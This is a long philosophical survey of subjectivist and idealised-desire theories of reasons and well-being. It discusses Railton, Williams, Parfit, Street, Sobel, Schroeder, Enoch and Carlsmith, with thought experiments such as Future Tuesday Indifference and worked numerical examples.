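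Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, including his dehydration, his tastes and the effects of various drinks on him, and not because his counterpart would want him to drink them. The counterpart's wish only reflects these facts. Railton compares the wish to the confidence of a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and is one-fifth confident that it will decay at a certain rate. If the objective probability is one fifth, it explains her confidence rather than the reverse.

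This seems to move Railton towards objectivism, but the facts he has in mind include facts about the person's psychology, and he doesn't assume that everyone has the same basic interests. A person with different dispositions would have a different good. So a theorist can deny that the counterpart's wishes create a person's good and still hold that it depends on what the person is like. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that the analysis can easily achieve everything Railton wants from it.

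### Why the ideal counterpart should be an adviser

It might seem simpler to say that people should do what their ideal counterparts would do in their place. On this exemplar model, the counterpart is someone to imitate. The two models differ as follows:

- Exemplar: $A$ has a reason to do $x$ if $A^+$ would want to do $x$ himself in $A$'s circumstances.
- Adviser: $A$ has a reason to do $x$ if $A^+$ would want $A$, as $A$ actually is, to do $x$ in those circumstances.

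The exemplar model gives absurd results when a person's reason to act comes from one of his failings. Railton observes that $A^+$ doesn't want any more information for himself, because he knows there is none left to get. If we had to imitate him, a lost walker would have no reason to look at a map. But $A^+$ may well want $A$ to learn more, so the adviser model gives the right answer.

Smith makes the same point about self-control. In his example, a man desires only pleasure and the absence of pain for their own sake. He can eat a chocolate now or an apple, and the apple would bring him more pleasure in the long run. His ideal counterpart would eat the apple without difficulty. But the chocolate is so tempting that the actual man wants it more, and he can make himself choose the apple only by a painful act of self-control. The exemplar model implies that he has most reason to eat the apple,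 however painful the self-control is.

On the adviser model it depends on the pain. Suppose the apple is worth 10 units of pleasure to him in the long run, the chocolate is worth 7, and self-control costs him $s$ units of pain. His counterpart wants him to eat the apple only if

$$10 - s > 7$$

that is, only if $s$ is less than 3. If the effort would cost him 5, his counterpart would rather he ate the chocolate. The final desire is the same throughout, but the counterpart takes account of a weakness he doesn't share.

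In a better-known example, which Smith took from Gary Watson, a squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. His ideal counterpart would not be angry, and would walk across the court and shake hands. But if the actual player went near his opponent, he would probably hit him, so his counterpart would advise him to leave the court.

In 1978, Robert Shope called the underlying mistake the conditional fallacy. A philosopher commits it when she explains a fact by what would happen under some condition, without noticing that the condition would change that fact. The lost walker has a reason to look at the map because he doesn't know where he is. If we imagine him omniscient to find out what he has reason to do, he no longer has that reason.

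The adviser model avoids this, but it requires $A^+$ to set aside the desires he has as an ideal agent when he considers what to want for $A$. Railton concedes that this may be psychologically impossible. Making him ideal may disturb the interests we were trying to discover, much as asking people about their preferences can alter their answers. Railton doesn't think this justifies scepticism about people's interests, but he accepts that we would need to allow for the disturbance.

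The counterpart must also care what happens to $A$. Railton provides for this by asking what $A^+$ would want to want if he were in $A$'s place, so that his concern for $A$ is a kind of self-concern. It is reasonable to assume that most people have self-concern, but it is one of the desires the actual person brings to the procedure. Someone who hated himself might have a counterpart who wished him ill.

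### Errors and desires that involve no error

These procedures correct several failings. The man with the petrol has a false belief. Lonnie doesn't know enough about what will make him feel better, and the man who supports a development hasn't imagined what it would be like. The man tempted by the chocolate knows that the apple is the better means to what he wants, but doesn't want the apple enough. In most of these cases the final desires survive the correction. Once Lonnie is fully informed, he stops wanting milk, but he wants to feel better just as much as before.

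Imagination and Brandt's treatment can go further, because they can add or remove final desires. The person who tries pineapple may acquire a liking for its taste that he had no reason to expect, and the man who grew up poor may stop wanting money for its own sake. So correction need not lead to collapse. To represent this, we can add a third input to the idealisation:

$$I(D, B, P) = (D^*, B^*)$$

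As before, $D$ is the person's final desires and $B$ is his beliefs. $P$ is his dispositions to gain or lose desires when he learns or imagines something. Full information can make people's beliefs more alike, because the facts are the same for everybody, but $D$ and $P$ still differ from one person to another. The ideal counterpart therefore depends on what the actual person already wants and how he would react to the truth.

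It is also unclear whether someone who doesn't react has made any mistake. Railton allows that reason and logic may not require a person to adjust a desire to what he has learned, and that the change may be "merely psychological". Smith thinks reason does have a role here. He interprets Williams's point about imagination as a requirement of coherence between what people enjoy imagining and what they are disposed to bring about. A man who enjoys vividly imagining his friend's recovery but isn't disposed to help it along would be open to criticism. But if he imagined it just as vividly and felt nothing, his indifference would be coherent.

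### Why Williams accepts the dependence on the agent

Williams addresses this consequence with the case of a man who needs medicine but has no interest in preserving his health. Williams thinks that when people say the man has a reason to take it, they often mean that deep down he wants to be well. But if he really doesn't care, his indifference rests on no false belief, and deliberating from his other motivations wouldn't change it, Williams concludes that he has no internal reason, meaning one tied to his own motivations, to pursue what he needs.

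The alternative would be an external reason, which a person has whatever is in his $S$. Williams's example comes from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to join. His family might still say that there is a reason for him to do so. Williams argues against them roughly as follows:

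1. If something is a reason for Owen to act, he must be able to act for that reason, and it would then help to explain his action.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally. The supposed external reason holds whether or not he is motivated, so it can't explain his action by itself. His *believing* in it might.
3. He doesn't believe in it yet, so he would have to acquire the belief and a new motivation along with it. Moving speeches from his family might bring this about, but anyone who defends external reasons needs Owen to get there by deliberating correctly.
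4. Deliberation has to start from motivations he already has. If these would lead him to join the army, he had an internal reason all along. If they would not, he has nothing from which to reach the new motivation.

The argument depends on step 4. An opponent could say that Owen might come to see that family honour is a reason, without deriving this from anything he wanted before. Williams asks what Owen would then believe. If Owen would believe that family honour would move anyone who deliberated rationally, that is the claim that was in doubt. This is a good reply to someone who explains reasons in terms of rational deliberation, but Parfit takes the notion of a reason to be basic and would reject Williams's explanation.

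Williams thinks we lose little by giving up external reasons. We can still tell someone that he is cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, or that things would be a lot nicer if he changed. But if nothing in his $S$ would lead him to change, we can't add that he is irrational, a charge Williams calls "bluff". In his view, irrationality isn't usually what is wrong with egoists. He also denies that we can define a notion of rational action that is in no way relative to a person's existing motivations.

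Williams had another motive for tying people's reasons to what they already care about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work tries to explain how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. Owen's case shows why this might matter. If Owen had external reasons, his family could be right that he should join the army even though everything he cares about counts against it. Williams's theory rules out that claim, but it also rules out similar claims about someone whose deepest projects are cruel.

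## Wrong desires that survive correction

Critics of subjectivism have invented several characters to show how much a theory like Williams's permits. Each has a wrong desire, meaning a final desire that seems pointless or abhorrent even though the character makes no mistake of fact or logic. The philosopher Sharon Street, who defends these characters, calls them "ideally coherent eccentrics". Sobel (2017) also uses the name in *How to be a Subjectivist*.

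### The eccentrics

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in parks and on well-kept lawns. He supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. More information wouldn't change his desire, because he already knows that nobody has any use for the totals. Making his desires coherent wouldn't change it either, since everything else he does serves his counting. Imagining a life with friends and absorbing work might, if he had never done so before, but then subjectivists could say that his informed self prefers that life. He is a counterexample to their view only if he understands exactly what the alternatives are like and never regrets his choice. Sobel finds it less clear that such a man would do better to go back to the cocktail party. Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for him.

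Warren Quinn's radio man is a stranger case. He tends to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and has no other purpose. Neither more information nor the axioms of decision theory would remove this tendency. Smith's requirement that people's dispositions match what they enjoy imagining might, since the man takes no pleasure in the thought of radios playing. But the case may not be a problem for subjectivism. Quinn used it to argue that a bare tendency to act can't make an action worth doing, and a subjectivist can agree, because tending to do something isn't a way of valuing it. Sobel looks for the source of reasons in attitudes such as liking, loving and wanting, so if the man loved having radios on, his case would be like the grass-counter's.

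Allan Gibbard describes a coherent anorexic who would rather starve to death than have a body plump enough to keep her alive. Many people with anorexia misjudge their own size or are torn about eating, so accurate information or more coherent desires might help them. Gibbard's character sees her body accurately, knows that she will die, and has no other desire strong enough to make her hesitate. Vividly imagining the years she is giving up might change her mind. If it didn't, her desire would survive every procedure from Sidgwick's to Railton's.

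Parfit imagines a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. He cares normally about his future experiences except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He knows all this in advance, so more information would not correct his desires. Vividly imagining the agony has a better chance, since the usual problem with future pain is that people foresee it but don't "fore-feel" it, in Sidgwick's phrase. Making his desires more coherent looks more promising still, because a single desire to avoid pain would be more general and unified than one with an exception for Tuesdays. But he could also remove the exception by ceasing to care about future pain on any day, and his life would then be much worse even though his desires were more coherent.

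Gibbard also imagined a coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants other people to suffer. The torturer discussed earlier only wanted fun, and would stop if he found something more amusing. Caligula wouldn't stop, because he wants others to suffer for its own sake. Accurate information about his victims makes him better at hurting them, and he enjoys imagining their pain. His desire is also fully general, since he wants *everyone* else to suffer.

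Some followers of Kant deny that such a man could be coherent. Christine Korsgaard argues that he can't value his own ends without also valuing other people, and Julia Markovits argues that immoral action always involves some incoherence. Sobel (2016) disputes Markovits's argument in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* He has since remarked that immorality seems mean and selfish, but not necessarily self-contradictory.

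The last kind of case is an adaptive preference, a desire that someone has because her circumstances ruled out anything better. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose a woman who grew up where girls don't go to school has no wish to learn to read. Correction could help a good deal, because she may falsely believe that reading is useless to women and may never have imagined what it would be like. But deprivation can also affect how people react to what they learn. She might learn everything there is to know about reading and feel nothing, in which case full information wouldn't give her any wish to read.

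Her indifference seems wrong because of where it came from. But disqualifying every desire that a person formed because she had no alternative would exclude too much. A runner who loses a leg and stops wanting to win marathons has also adapted, and sensibly. To distinguish his adaptation from hers, we seem to need a view about what people should be able to have. Martha Nussbaum offers one in her list of central human capabilities, which includes education. The list may well be right, but relying on it means stipulating what the woman's informed desires were supposed to reveal.

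### Parfit's agony argument

Caligula was never likely to convert many subjectivists, because a lot of them had already accepted that people's reasons to be moral depend on what they care about. Parfit looked for a reason that has nothing to do with morality and that hardly anyone would give up. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, notes that of Parfit's three arguments against subjectivism, this is the only one he calls "decisive":

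1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid any agony that they will suffer later.
2. Someone could be fully informed and consistent and still have no present desire that avoiding this agony would serve.
3. If subjectivism is true, such a person has no reason to avoid it.
4. So subjectivism is false.

The argument has to be about *future* agony because of how Parfit defines agony. A sensation counts as agony only if the person who has it dislikes it intensely, and nobody has reasons for or against such dislikes. Anyone in agony therefore wants it to stop, and a subjectivist can easily explain why that person has a reason to stop it. But we can only dislike what we are feeling now, so a man may know that he will be desperate for tomorrow's pain to end and still not care about it today.

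Smith denies that this man could be consistent. He argues that someone who cares about present pain but not future pain, or about pain on every day except Tuesday, is making an arbitrary distinction, and that his desires would be more coherent without it. Parfit replies that a distinction is arbitrary only if it makes no difference to what there is reason to want. To criticise the man, Smith must say that there is reason to mind an ordeal less if it is less painful, but not if it falls on a Tuesday. These are claims about which features of an event are worth caring about, and subjectivists deny that any such claims are true. Broome made much the same objection to the moderate Humean, who needed to know which differences between outcomes count.

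Sobel thinks this begs the question, because a subjectivist could also say that people have reasons to want certain things, provided those reasons come from their other desires. That seems right, but it doesn't rescue Smith's appeal to coherence. So a subjectivist who wants to criticise the man should look for some other desire of his that gives him a reason to care.

### Street's defence of the eccentrics

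Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) denies that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. On her view, a person's reasons depend on what follows from his own values, so the eccentrics have whatever reasons their strange values give them. She argues that this conclusion seems absurd only because philosophers describe the eccentrics so briefly. When we fill in the details, we find a creature very unlike ourselves, and it no longer seems obvious that he is making a mistake.

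Street's treatment of the man who ignores Tuesdays shows how this is supposed to work. Richard Chappell (2009) explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that she distinguishes two versions of him. In the first, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for Tuesday to spare himself some lesser pain later in the week, and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it. The Monday man and the Tuesday man are practically two agents at war, so when he strikes us as irrational, we may be reacting to what one does to the other. The second man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while it is happening. She supposes that an odd evolutionary history has given him a regular cycle of detachment. He no longer seems irrational, because he experiences pain on Tuesdays as a Buddhist monk might experience hot coals, calmly and without suffering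 in the usual way.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't an example of Future Tuesday Indifference. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences depend on how the pain feels to him, not on the day itself. To test the original idea, we should keep the way pain feels to him the same on every day. Suppose Indy can choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, and that a machine will produce the experience in either case. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will first convince him that it is Wednesday, so that his detachment doesn't set in. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man did at the start.

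This is a strong objection to Street's use of the example, because Indy seemed reasonable on learning that Tuesday's pain had stopped hurting him. Describing Caligula more fully adds no such detail, since his victims suffer just as much. A man who feels no affection, shame or pity may be more like a member of another species than like a bad human being. That would be a good reason to doubt our intuitions about what he has reason to do, but an equally good reason to doubt any intuition that he does nothing irrational.

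Street tries to explain why we *thought* there was a reason to avoid agony, rather than explaining the reason itself or looking for a desire to support it. Her explanation works better for the grass-counter, whose life harms nobody and might suit him, than for people who will hate what they have chosen.

### Letting the future sufferer supply the reason

Sobel agrees with Parfit that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. He also grants that a fully informed person might be unmoved by the prospect of it. But he argues that subjectivism still gives that person a reason to avoid the agony, because once it begins he will want very much to be out of it. Sobel proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle: if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help himself get it.

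For this to work, the dislike that makes a sensation agony must be the kind of attitude that subjectivists can treat as a source of reasons. Parfit says it isn't, since a dislike can't be directed at the future and, unlike a desire, can't be fulfilled. Sobel answers that these features at most distinguish a dislike from *some* desires, such as the desire not to be in a state one dislikes, so a dislike could still be a desire of another sort. It also seems a very good candidate for a source of reasons, because subjectivists give authority to desires based on accurate information about their objects, and nobody knows better what a pain is like than the person who has it.

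The transfer principle applies to everyone, whether or not they care about their future selves, so one might wonder whether a subjectivist can consistently accept it. Sobel compares it with the principle that people have reason to take the means to their ends, which also applies to people who don't feel like following it, and to which no subjectivist objects. Neither principle specifies what is worth wanting, and the transfer principle gives a person no guidance until he cares about something for its own sake. Parfit suggested in conversation that a purely procedural requirement should restrict only what goes into deliberation, not what comes out of it. But Sobel notes that transitivity restricts what comes out, and everyone counts it as procedural.

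Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that Sobel's defence is circular. Sobel says that following the principle serves the agent's concerns. This assumes that the agent's future concerns count now, which is the point in dispute. Sobel also argues that people exist over time, so tomorrow's concerns belong to the same person as today's. Shemmer replies that his birthday ten years from now will be his own, but that gives him no reason to celebrate it today.

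He adds a counterexample. Suppose a man knows that he will lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to accumulating wealth. He doesn't think there is anything wrong with such a life, but it doesn't attract him now. The transfer principle implies that he has a reason to start working towards his future fortune, which is hard to believe.

Past desires raise another difficulty. If concerns from other times count, a boy's wish to drive a fire engine at age fifty should give him a reason to drive one when he reaches that age. Sobel can avoid this if only desires about the present moment are ultimate sources of reasons. The boy's wish was about a distant time, so it gives the fifty-year-old no reason. But Shemmer finds this restriction arbitrary, and he notes that most of what people want for its own sake lies in the future, like dancing tonight. He thinks future reasons only sometimes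 count now. People often misjudge what they currently care about, and this can give them a reason to adopt stable policies towards the future instead of trusting their present indifference to it.

Agony may be a safer case for the transfer principle than wealth. A man who will one day love money might reasonably regard that as a corruption of his character, or at least as somebody else's project, but no one needs to change his values to hate being burnt. If Sobel is right, he does explain the reason to avoid agony, but he does so by moving the desire from the person's present self to his future self.

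This makes the reply hard to extend. The grass-counter who never regrets anything has no future aversion to appeal to. The anorexic will be averse to the pain of starving, but she will have no desires once she is dead, so the principle can't give her a reason to want the years she loses. In Caligula's case, the aversion belongs to his victims. Thomas Nagel asked why, if a person's reasons extend beyond what he wants at the moment, they should stop at the limits of his own life. Sobel answers that a person's future concerns are still *his* concerns, while other people's are not. That is a principled place to stop, but it means that the victims' aversion gives Caligula no reason to spare them.

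Sobel is not worried by the charge that he has given up subjectivism. On his resulting view, all reasons still come from concerns that people had no reason to have. Parfit says elsewhere that theories like this are "built on sand", because every chain of reasons begins with a desire we have no reason to have. But Parfit also thinks we have no reason to dislike the sensations that make up agony, and he still holds that this dislike can give us reasons.

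### Reasons that any desire would support

Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) keeps the dependence on the agent's present desires and tries to make it harmless. He begins with two people who have heard that there will be dancing at tonight's party. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and not for Bradley. Schroeder generalises from this roughly as follows:

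> A fact is a reason for a person to do something if and only if it helps explain why doing it would promote the object of some desire that he has.

On Schroeder's account, an action promotes something if it makes that thing more likely than doing nothing would. This condition is very easy to meet, and he uses it to argue that some reasons don't depend on any *particular* desire. For example, whatever someone wants, he is a little more likely to get it if his beliefs about the world are true, so everyone has some reason to avoid mistakes. If he lost the desire that supported this reason, any other desire would support it instead. Schroeder hopes that moral reasons are like this too. They would then be categorical in effect, although desires would still explain them.

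Agony almost fits this pattern. It destroys a person's concentration and interrupts his plans, so avoiding it helps him get nearly anything he might want. But a dying man might know that his last hour will be agony, and his only remaining desires might concern matters he can no longer influence. Avoiding the agony would not make any of these desires more likely to be fulfilled. If Parfit is right, the man still has as much reason to avoid it as anyone.

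Caligula's desire that people suffer might well give him a reason to relieve someone's pain, for instance if the victim would otherwise die and suffer no more. But it is very odd to explain this reason by saying that her pain counts in favour of relieving it because relieving it would serve a desire for more pain. The explanation remains odd even if, as Schroeder could say, the reason is just the victim's pain and the desire is only a background condition for its being a reason, so that Caligula needn't think about himself when he acts on it.

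There is also the matter of weight. Suppose we measured a reason by multiplying the strength of the desire, $s$, by the increase in the probability of satisfying it, $\Delta P$:

$$w = s \times \Delta P$$

Suppose a reason's weight is the strength of a desire multiplied by how much an act raises the chance of satisfying it. If Caligula's desire for suffering has a strength of 10 and torturing someone raises the chance of satisfying it by 0.5, his reason to torture has a weight of 5. If stopping would raise the chance of satisfying another equally strong desire by only 0.001, his reason to stop has a weight of 0.01. Showing that he has *some* reason to stop would therefore achieve very little. Schroeder rejects this way of measuring reasons. He holds that a reason's weight is the weight it is correct to place on it in deliberation, and that everyone who deliberates shares the reasons that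 settle what is correct. Sobel isn't persuaded by Schroeder's arguments for this view, and the case against Caligula now mostly depends on it. Schroeder does explain a reason to stop without appealing to Caligula's desires at other times or to other people's desires. But to show that this reason is strong enough to matter, he must show that any set of desires, including Caligula's, supports giving great weight to other people's pain.

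### Condemning Caligula without calling him irrational

Many subjectivists follow Williams in accepting that Caligula may have no reason to stop, although what he does is monstrous. Sobel says that "everyone ought to be moral" is true if "ought" expresses a moral requirement, but false if it expresses what each person has most reason to do. People who don't separate the two meanings may think they have found a reason for Caligula to stop when they have only found that he is wicked.

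Sobel also offers several explanations of why people are so confident that everyone has a reason to be moral. He cites polls suggesting that over 95 per cent of Americans think there is at least a decent chance that God exists and that a moral life improves one's afterlife. On that view, immorality is a terrible gamble even for the selfish. People who behave badly also tend to get caught, and most of us don't want to hurt strangers. We tell children stories in which villains come to a bad end. All this gives nearly everyone strong ordinary, desire-based reasons to be moral, and people could easily assume that everyone has these reasons.

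These explanations probably account for some of our confidence, but they work less well for someone who has understood the example. She can stipulate that Caligula will never be caught and has no afterlife to fear, and she may still think that his victim's screams give him a reason to stop. Sobel admits that this counts against subjectivism. He accepts this because subjectivism handles matters of taste so well: liking chocolate more than vanilla surely does give someone a reason to choose chocolate. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) argues that nobody has a plausible rival explanation of such reasons. Subjectivism could still be wrong about torture even if it is right about taste.

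Even if Caligula has no reason to stop, we can have reasons to stop him. Most of us badly want his victims not to suffer, and on a subjectivist theory that desire gives us excellent reasons to restrain him. Similarly, villagers can have every reason to shoot a man-eating tiger that has no reason to leave them alone. But if the theory is right, we can't truthfully tell Caligula that he is overlooking something that counts in favour of stopping. Our own reasons also depend on our caring. A bystander who felt nothing for the victims, and whose other desires would gain nothing from their rescue, would have no more reason to intervene than Caligula has to stop.

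Subjectivists also have to account for the reasons that Caligula does have. Chappell argues in *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010) that Parfit's complaint about agony is more ambitious than it needs to be. It relies on a reason that everyone supposedly has, so it counts as much against nihilists, who believe that there are no reasons, as against subjectivists. He prefers the case of Bob, who is wondering whether to torture a puppy. A nihilist says that Bob has no reason to do it, but a subjectivist has to say that he has one if it would serve the right sort of desire, and that, as far as reasons are concerned, he should do it if nothing else he wants counts against it. Finding him a reason to refrain would not remove his reason to torture. Schroeder can reply that the reason to torture might have almost no weight, but if subjectivists let the strength of a desire determine the weight of a reason,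 they have to say that the more Bob wants to torture the puppy, the more reason he has to do it.

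## Which correction is the right one, and what justifies it

Subjectivists mostly agree that a person's reasons or good depend on what he would want after some correction, but they disagree about the correction. Sidgwick asks for a perfect forecast, Brandt for repeated reminders of the facts, Lewis for full imagination, and Williams for sound deliberation without false beliefs. These procedures can lead to different conclusions about the same person. The man who grew up poor has no false beliefs about money, so Williams's procedure might leave his love of it unchanged, whereas Brandt's reminders might destroy it. A subjectivist needs some reason to prefer one procedure to the other, but he can't say that it is better at finding out whether money is worth wanting for its own sake, because on his theory that question has no answer until he has chosen a procedure.

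### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, doubts that most subjectivists have any good reason to correct desires. He compares correcting desires to maintaining a watch. If we want to know the time, it makes sense to change the battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a neglected watch may be slow. But if the time were simply whatever this watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and we would lose that reason for changing it.

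The argument, which Sobel sets out in detail before replying to it, goes roughly as follows:

1. We have reason to improve a procedure if it tracks something independent of it, because the improved version will track that thing better.
2. If people's desires make things valuable, there is no independent value for better desires to track.
3. So subjectivists can't say that they correct desires in order to track value better.
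4. Subjectivism is attractive because it connects a person's good with what he cares about, and this supports using the desires he actually has.
5. So correcting desires is ad hoc, unless subjectivists can justify it in some other way.

The obvious alternative justification for correction is that it gives more plausible verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that someone could construct any number of theories to fit a given set of verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. A subjectivist with no other justification would just be adjusting the theory to match verdicts they already accepted.

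Lewis appealed to ordinary practice. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we then trust our reactions more. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that imagination helps them detect value that is already there. A subjectivist denies that assumption, so he can't rely on the practice without reinterpreting it.

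### Sobel's reply

Sobel answers that correction does track something independent, but that it tracks the nature of the thing desired, not its value. He imagines a test of which ice cream flavour somebody likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will prefer. Their precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and her reaction then determines which is her favourite. In the same way, information shows a person what an option would really be like, and his reaction determines whether it is good for him.

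Sobel argues that accurate information gives a desire more authority because a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not for the thing as it is. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart wants a happy marriage to him, and no such marriage is available. If wanting something makes it good, it seems reasonable to require that the person really wants *that thing*. Sobel also doubts that subjectivists chose full information to get the results they wanted, because nobody can easily predict what a fully informed person would want.

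He also rejects step 4. A visitor to an unfamiliar town asks people with similar tastes where to eat, and doesn't feel that they are imposing an alien good on him. A dish he has never heard of suits him if he would love it, even though he doesn't desire it yet. And giving authority to every desire a person actually has would include the cravings he wishes he didn't have, so it would hardly prevent alienation.

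This is the sort of answer Enoch asked for, but it justifies less correction than many subjectivists want. It supports requiring people to know what an option is like, and Sobel notes that this doesn't require knowing every truth. It doesn't support requiring desires to be coherent or formed in a calm mood. It also fits the marriage case better than the pineapple case, because learning about the marriage exposes a mistake in a desire the woman already has, while someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire to correct, and tasting it gives him a new one.

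In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintains his challenge against Sobel. He observes that philosophers who explain value by our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than counting all of them. Donald Hubin tried to avoid hypothetical desires by privileging the final desires a person actually has and using information only to find the means to them. The ice-cream taster, for instance, may have wanted an enjoyable flavour all along. Enoch thinks this restriction also needs a justification, and even with one it would leave everyone's final desires unchanged.

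Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. He thinks subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Distinguishing these roles helps, because a justification for one need not justify another. Telling the man in Williams's example that his glass contains petrol helps him get the gin he wants, while giving somebody his first taste of pineapple may change what he wants.

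### The comparison with colour

Marko Jurjako defends idealisation by comparing reasons with colours. Suppose that being red is just looking red to people. It doesn't follow that a white shirt turns red under a red lamp, because we can say that what counts is how the shirt looks in daylight to people with normal sight. So a property can depend on our responses without depending on all of them.

That seems right, but colour may be a poor model for *full* information. We choose daylight and normal sight because they are common and let people agree about which things are red. Neither reason supports choosing ever sharper eyesight. Blood doesn't look evenly red under a microscope, but nobody concludes that it was never red. By analogy, the desires that count might be those of ordinary people in good conditions rather than those of somebody who knows everything. To justify more correction than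 that, Jurjako would have to show that it serves some purpose of talking about reasons.

In his 2024 book *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako is willing to revise ordinary thinking about reasons. A revisionist can admit that people wrongly take imagination to detect independent value, but keep the practice of imagining things fully and justify it differently. Enoch concedes that his argument is much weaker against this kind of theory. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, asks why we should keep the practice. People plausibly have the concept of a moral reason because they want to say that some things matter regardless of what anyone cares about. If nothing matters in that way, we could give up the concept. The objection is less troubling for a theory of what is good for a person, since many people already believe that this depends partly on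 what the person likes.

Jurjako also suggests that revision might be unnecessary. In some experiments, people who read about a moral disagreement say that both sides could be right, which sounds like a belief that morality depends on people's minds. Sun doubts this interpretation, because the participants may be imagining the two sides in different situations. Participants are also more likely to insist that somebody is mistaken when the act is seriously wrong, such as robbing a bank. Sun's explanation is that it is hard to imagine a situation in which robbing a bank would be permissible, which has nothing to do with whether moral facts are independent of minds.

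### Whether full information gives one answer

Even if subjectivists are entitled to correct desires with information, the information may not produce a single set of desires. David Velleman, Sobel himself, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published criticisms of full-information theories between 1988 and 1995. Sobel says they doubted whether anyone could perfectly forecast all the lives open to a person. He still prefers informed-desire theories to their rivals, but considers these criticisms among the serious objections to informed-desire theories.

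Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, and that the representation may affect what someone wants. Suppose a smoker learns his chance of getting lung cancer from a table of figures, or from a film about one patient's last months. Both may be accurate, but the film may make him want to stop and the table may not. Showing him both doesn't settle the matter, because we would still have to decide how long he should spend on each and which he should see last.

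Some experiences also exclude others. Sobel's example is a first kiss. A person could have had any of many first kisses, and full information would include what each would have been like. But after a few, she can no longer experience a kiss as somebody who has never kissed anyone. Erasing her memory each time would not solve this, because to compare the kisses she must eventually remember them all, and she will then remember each as one of many.

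Whole lives are harder still to compare. A person would need unshaken faith to know from within what it is like to be a nun who has it, and would need to lack that faith to know the life of a contented atheist. If she remembers both lives without sharing either outlook, she may have lost what made each attractive. If she adopts one of the outlooks to judge them, she isn't comparing the lives neutrally. Rosati's criticism depends on this problem of fitting different people's perspectives into one mind.

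The order of experiences can also matter. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Suppose Nora cares equally about her own good and other people's, and that to be fully informed she must both read this novel and spend a year nursing the dying. Let $w$ be the weight she gives to other people's good and $1-w$ the weight she gives her own, so $w$ starts at 0.5. The novel lowers $w$ by 0.2. Nursing raises $w$ by 0.3 if $w$ is at least 0.5 when she starts, because she is then open to her patients. Otherwise she finds the work a burden, and $w$ falls by 0.1. So $w$ ends at 0.2 if she reads the novel first, and at 0.6 if she nurses first.

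$$\text{Nursing, then novel: } 0.5 \to 0.8 \to 0.6$$

$$\text{Novel, then nursing: } 0.5 \to 0.3 \to 0.2$$

She now has to choose a career. Medicine would bring 10 units of good to others and 2 to herself, and banking would bring 2 to others and 10 to herself. If she nursed first, medicine scores

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.8$$

and banking scores 5.2, so she wants to be a doctor. If she read the novel first, medicine scores 3.6 and banking 8.4, so she wants to be a banker. Both versions of Nora have read the same book and done the same work, and neither has any false beliefs.

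Repeating the experiences doesn't help. If Nora keeps going through them in the same order, with $w$ kept between 0 and 1, the Nora who nursed first settles at 0.8 after each reading of the novel, and the other falls to 0. Averaging the two original results gives 0.4, which favours banking, but neither fully informed Nora gives others that weight, and we would have to explain why both orders should count equally.

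The numbers are invented, and some people might reach the same result in any order. But the problem arises whenever someone's reaction to one experience depends on earlier ones, as it often does. The ice-cream testers could treat the effects of order as interference because they wanted to know how each flavour normally tastes. It is much less clear what the nursing interferes with, since the nursing is one of the things Nora needed to know about.

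### Choosing a procedure

This kind of subjectivism was once Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of value, and his essay explains why he came to doubt it. He begins with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose programmers wrote a single goal, making paperclips, into a fixed place in its design. We could find out what Clippy wants just by reading that goal, so it would be pointless to idealise Clippy by giving it more knowledge and then checking that its goal hadn't changed.

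People's cares, habits and principles conflict, and we can't directly observe their final desires. The idealisation is supposed to turn those cares, habits and principles into a settled set of desires, $D^*$, and the subjectivist says that the person's values are whatever $D^*$ contains. He therefore can't compare $D^*$ with the person's real values to see whether the procedure has distorted them. If an altruist would become an egoist by reading a novel, it is hard to say whether the novel would enlighten him or brainwash him. We can't settle this by asking whether the same influence could have persuaded him of anything at all. People become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing, while the novel might work only because of what it says and still be brainwashing.

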